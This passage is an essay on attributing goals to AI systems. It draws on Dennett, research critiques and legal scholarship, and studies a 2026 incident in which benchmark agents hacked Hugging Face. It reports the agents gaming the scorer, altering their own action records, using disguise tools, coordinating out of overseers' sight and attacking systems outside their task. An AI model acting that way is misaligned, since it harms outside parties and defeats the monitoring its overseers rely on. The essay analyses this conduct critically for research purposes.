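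For Dennett, a goal that lasts for only one conversation can still be real, like the clerk's goal of processing refunds while she is at work. But someone deciding how to change the behaviour needs to know whether the goal belongs to one conversation or appears under every persona, because rewriting the instructions will remove the first kind of goal but may not affect the second.

Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model in closely related situations, changing what it should believe in each one, and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If a model misleads a customer when the lie would work but not when the customer can check the facts, a fixed response is a poor explanation of its behaviour. This wouldn't rule out role-play, since a model playing a liar well would behave the same way, so the experimenter would have to vary the role as well.

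### Cheese, mozzarella and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no number of experiments can measure goals objectively. They say that measurements of goal-directedness show only how well a system fits the model someone has used to describe it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern the formulas. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so they say that every mouse is equally directed towards it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse will end up in it whichever way it turns, and a researcher could describe the mouse as collecting black holes. These cases are less damaging than they look, because the MEG score is zero for every mouse in a maze without cheese, which is correct if the score measures evidence of a goal. Similarly, a mouse gives no evidence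 of wanting to reach the black hole if its choices make no difference to whether it does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such problems could easily be fixed, and that Everitt and colleagues' method might deal with some of them.

Their more serious objection concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only the protein. It may want the cheese now or be just as happy to eat it tomorrow. One can always add another condition and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. Similarly, if a language model seems to be blocking people's access to its own server, one can ask what exactly it is trying to prevent. Rajcic and Søgaard think that what counts as wanting something is open to negotiation, and conclude that goals must be measured within simulations of social practices.

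Experiments can settle some of this without any negotiation. If the mouse runs just as fast to mozzarella, its goal wasn't limited to cheddar. No series of tests can rule out every possible condition on a goal, but that is equally true of people's goals. Someone who wants a cup of tea may have no view about whether a cup of tea in zero gravity would do. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could fit someone equally well, with no further fact about which is right. A goal can be vague in some cases and still clearly exclude many outcomes.

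Rajcic and Søgaard also object that most formulas assume a single agent. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects it to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first expects. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. This limits what we can calculate about AI agents that work with people and with one another, but Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

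Looking for goals inside a system is one possible way to avoid these problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose testing whether a system's behaviour is nearly ideal for many goals that only a few outcomes would satisfy. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they also trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work in general, because different systems may pursue the same goal by very different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may find cheese every time without any internal state that stands for cheese.

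They tested the idea by training up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw numbers. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode their goals directly. But the classifier may just have been too simple, as they partly concede, and raw numbers are a difficult place to look. Anyone could have identified a network's task by giving it some examples and checking its answers. The result is therefore evidence against this method of finding goals, not evidence that the networks lack them.

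Research on mice offers Rajcic and Søgaard better support. In a 2024 study, Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that tracked how far the animal had progressed towards a goal, whatever the goal was. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as meaning that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself to reach it. If AI systems work in a similar way, researchers may not find an internal state that stands for each goal, even when the systems' behaviour is strongly goal-directed. This would be a problem for people who identify goals with internal representations, but not for Dennett, who never required them.

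Rajcic and Søgaard recommend running AI agents in realistic simulations and observing how persistent their behaviour is, how they respond to norms and how they affect events. This seems a good way to find out what the agents will do. However, persistence is much of what the formulas were meant to measure, and two people who watch the same simulation can agree on how persistent the behaviour is. Rajcic and Søgaard have shown that measuring goals requires a description, and that some descriptions are too vague to use. But if the patterns that a good description picks out are really in the behaviour, it doesn't follow that the observer supplies the goal.

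### Comparisons with research on ape language

In the 1970s, several research groups taught apes to use signs and reported that the apes were learning language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences, but he later studied films of Nim and concluded that many of his signs copied or responded to what his teachers had just signed.

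Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the mistakes of early ape-language research repeated in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They criticise both fields for attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they were testing. A transcript in which a model writes that it must avoid being shut down is memorable, much like the story of the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. But a reader can't tell what the transcript shows without knowing how often this happens and what the model writes when nobody has given it a reason to resist.

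In one respect the danger is greater with language models. Washoe had to learn every sign from people, so a new combination was at least surprising. A language model is trained on many stories in which machines resist their makers, and it can produce another whether or not it has any such goal. Experimenters who tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and leave it only one way to do so, can also prompt the behavior they observe, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs.

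The comparison doesn't show that AI systems have no goals. Nim's failure to make sentences left open whether he wanted things, and later researchers learned a good deal about what apes know about one another by designing better experiments, as Kano and colleagues did with the barrier. Researchers studying language models also have advantages that Terrace lacked. They can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, remove one sentence from its instructions and count how often its behaviour changes. If a model resists being shut down in 40 per cent of runs when this would protect its task, and in 38 per cent when it would not, the goal of protecting the task explains almost none of the resistance. If the second figure is 2 per cent, that goal explains most of it, and the experimenter can then test whether the goal came from the instructions.

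## What investigators and courts say about the goals of deployed systems

An experimenter can rerun a model with one sentence of its instructions removed, but after a system has caused harm in a real incident, investigators usually have only records from which to work out what it was trying to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators inside and outside OpenAI then gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to achieve.

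The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do, and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a shared board, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

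### Stolen answers or a scorer to fool

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference matters in practice because blocking access to the solutions would stop an agent that wanted to copy them, but not one that wanted to learn how to fool the scorer.

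The best evidence for METR's view is that the agents already had the flags. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the full report, within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and inferred from it that the scorer would check a record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

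The intentional stance is useful for predicting mistakes like this. Someone who knew what the agents had read would have expected them to look for a way to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, while someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have expected them to submit their flags and finish. The agents spent days looking for such a way. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, and collect clues about the scorer. The search for clues led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs.

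Agents' behavior also depended on what they had already seen. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in their record, because they thought the scorer would find it there. Poisoned agents were often very interested in erasing past entries, and some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. A fixed habit of tampering would not explain this pattern, although agents were not randomly assigned to the poisoned and unpoisoned groups.

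Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have several tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
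| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags hardly separate the two goals, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both tags. The model also picked a main motive for each agent: the scorer for about 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. But an agent might seek another agent's records for either reason, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

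OpenAI's description may be partly right, since an agent that expected to fail with its flag had a reason to look for a legitimate solution. However, many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to try to steal one. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these. METR's account therefore fits better overall, although some agents may have had no definite main goal. One agent that came to coordinate much of the attack wrote that old logs might contain "novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed.

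### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, to read most of the material. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may be too charitable and may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

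OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model can write down one reason and act on another. In this case the agents' actions support what they wrote. Nearly a hundred agents successfully tried out tools for disguising their actions, and an agent would have had no use for such tools unless it expected someone to check its record.

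### What the goal explained that training did not

OpenAI also attributes the incident to how it trained the models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It got access anyway, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During the test, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

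This explains why the agents were inclined to cheat, which a list of their goals cannot do, but it is less useful for predicting how they would cheat. Copying an answer, disguising a record and tricking a scorer are forms of "reward hacking", or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. To predict which of these the agents would try, an observer needs to know what they thought the scorer would check. According to The Decoder, METR has asked investigators to find out both what "motives" lay behind an incident and how training and deployment produced those motives. The second question was outside the scope of METR's work on Hugging Face.

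So far, the goal has mostly explained events after they happened. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and described what had surprised her. Some later events fit the goal but have other possible explanations. The agent that organised much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. The attack slowed on 12 July, when the agents had learned little about the scorer, but a large group of them had also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

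Researchers could get better evidence by telling new agents, truthfully, that the scorer doesn't look at how they got the flag. If the agents' goal is to pass, they should hand in the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. Wijk and colleagues could not try this experiment with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

In a related test, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its products and found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These preliminary results suggest that the models do not have the goal of passing by any means in every setting. They do not show whether the new instructions changed what a model was trying to do or only which methods it would use.

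### Holds, vetoes and apologies

Wanting to pass the test does not easily explain how the agents treated one another. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing but might help the others learn about the scorer. Many of these volunteers were poisoned and thought they had little to lose. Still, agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some wrote that they did so to help their "peers". OpenAI thinks the unofficial communication arose from training in which working together was useful.

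The agents also developed rules. An agent could put a HOLD on shared work or VETO another's plan, and shared files had owners. In one case, an agent noticed that a file was missing and its owner wasn't responding. The agent had a copy, but the team had agreed that only the owner would write the file. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Elsewhere, agents apologised for false alarms, and one pressed a reluctant volunteer to "honor" its promise.

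Unlike the copies in the naming game, these agents treated one another as having done something wrong, without instructions to approve or disapprove of anyone. That is closer to Brandom's picture of speakers who hold one another to their commitments. But the rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan and then went ahead. Much of the evidence also comes from the AI summaries that the investigators suspected of exaggerating the agents' coordination.

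The agents presumably learned about owners, vetoes and apologies from human text, so in one sense they were using a human practice, but no humans took part in it. Hugging Face's staff could not object on the board. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Many agents had noticed that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents that answer only to one another may have their own practice, but they are poor examples of participants in the practices of the people around them.

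### Who answers for what an agent does

People had to answer for the attack, although OpenAI's report describes the agents as acting "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". The report lists changes that the company will make to its security, monitoring, training and incident response, and describes missed warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, fixed the problems it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

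OpenAI shut down the main model and locked away its weights, the numbers produced by training. This contained a danger, much like taking a faulty car off the road, and did not require the model to make amends. In an Australian case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal, and it was again the company that had to answer, at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026.

An institution can say that a system had a goal and still hold someone else responsible for the result. A farmer may say that a dog wanted to catch his sheep and make its owner pay for the damage, and the owner's liability doesn't mean that the dog wanted nothing. A company's liability also doesn't show that AI plays no part in social practices, since small children take part in them even though their parents answer for much of what they do.

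It does show that agents lack a role that adults have. An agent can produce an explanation, but a parliamentary committee would still want one from the company. By Brandom's standard, this is a good reason to deny that the agents are full participants.

### Intent without a legal person

*The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal article by Gervais and Nay, proposes that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without treating the AI as a legal person. They argue that legal intent has never depended solely on what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he agreed in writing to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. US statutes allow software to form contracts that no person has reviewed, and the decision to use the software supplies the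 intent. Courts can also convict a corporation of a crime by attributing an employee's state of mind to it.

The proposal separates a system's status, such as whether it has rights, from how to treat its conduct. Suppose a company's purchasing agent accepts a supplier's offer. A judge could treat the acceptance as intentional and hold the company to it without regarding the agent as a person. Judges would weigh factors such as how autonomously the system acted. Gervais and Nay cite Dennett's intentional stance in support. They think the distinction between original and derived intentionality matters little here, since the law has never required intent to be original.

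They also tested how well an AI agent keeps to an objective by having it build a small web service while they introduced faults, such as missing software and damaged settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its approach but never switched objectives, and it succeeded most often when it faced all four kinds of fault at once. Courts commonly treat such persistence as evidence of purpose. But the experimenters had assigned the objective, so the result shows how persistently an agent follows instructions. It is less helpful for a case like Hugging Face, where the agents persisted in something their instructions ruled out.

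A legal finding of intent would also be weak evidence that a system has goals. When a court attributes an intention to a company, it is deciding who should bear a loss or a punishment, and the attribution can serve that purpose even if no employee had the intention. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a contract case but not in a criminal one. Dennett's criterion would give the same answer in both cases, because the type of case does not affect how well the intentional stance predicts the agent's behaviour.

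### A chatbot and its design

The main case Gervais and Nay discuss is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. According to the complaint, he had withdrawn from other relationships, and the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The plaintiff claimed that the company had designed a product that foreseeably endangered vulnerable users and had not protected them, not that the chatbot had meant to harm him.

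The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own creativity and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed. As Gervais and Nay read the decision, the court considered how the chatbot behaved and whether the company should have known that users could become dependent on it, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness did not settle the matter.

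They warn against reading too much into this ruling. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the complaint would be legally sufficient if its factual claims were true, so the court had not found that the design caused the boy's death. Their analysis also attributes the relevant intention to the company, which designed the chatbot to seem caring and keep people talking. A lawyer can argue this without claiming that the chatbot wanted anything.

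The same is true of *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 US appeals court decision about a recommendation algorithm that had shown a user a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The court held that the recommendation was the platform's own expressive activity, so the platform's legal immunity for what other people post did not cover it. Gervais and Nay accept that these courts did not adopt their theory of intent.

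### Liability in the United States and the European Union

US courts develop the rules on liability case by case, and Gervais and Nay note that states have added laws. A 2024 Colorado law, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties in advance based on a system's risk, and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases unless the defendant disproved it, but later withdrew the proposal.

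Both approaches leave responsibility with people and companies. The AI Act often refers to a system's "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, not a goal of the system's own. In 2017 the European Parliament went further and suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". Gervais and Nay think this is unnecessary, because the law of agents and corporations can already serve the same practical purposes as legal personhood for AI.

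### Risky agents without intentions

Gervais and Nay quote a passage from *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, a 2024 article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that compares AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks of harm. Ayres and Balkin say the law has two basic strategies for such cases. It can ascribe an intention or hold actors to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Gervais and Nay cite them as examples of people who deny that AI can have intentions because it lacks mental states. But the two pairs of writers are closer than that suggests, since both allow the law to ascribe an intention without finding one in a machine.

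The reasonableness standard has a clear advantage in a case like Hugging Face because a court could apply it without deciding whether the agents' goal was the scorer or the solutions. The court could ask whether a reasonable company, after the warnings in June and early July, would have run such persistent agents with reduced safeguards on tasks that might be impossible.

Even so, goals would matter to the answer, because they affect which harms a company should foresee. A company that knows its agents look for a way around every obstacle should expect them to do so when their task is blocked. A court that reasoned this way would be using the intentional stance as a method of prediction, without taking a view on whether the agents had minds.

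The two approaches differ more when a law requires intent, as many laws against breaking into computers do. If an employee had written that she should continue because her peers were doing it, a prosecutor could use this as evidence that she knew the attack was unauthorised. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, and a court cannot convict an agent. If no person intended the attack, there may be nobody to convict of a crime that requires intent, however deliberate the attack looks. Attributing the agents' conduct to the company would give prosecutors a defendant, but could punish the company for a purpose that nobody there had. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay focus on recklessness in deploying a system. A prosecutor would then have to prove that people at the company knew about the risk and ignored it, but not what the agents wanted.
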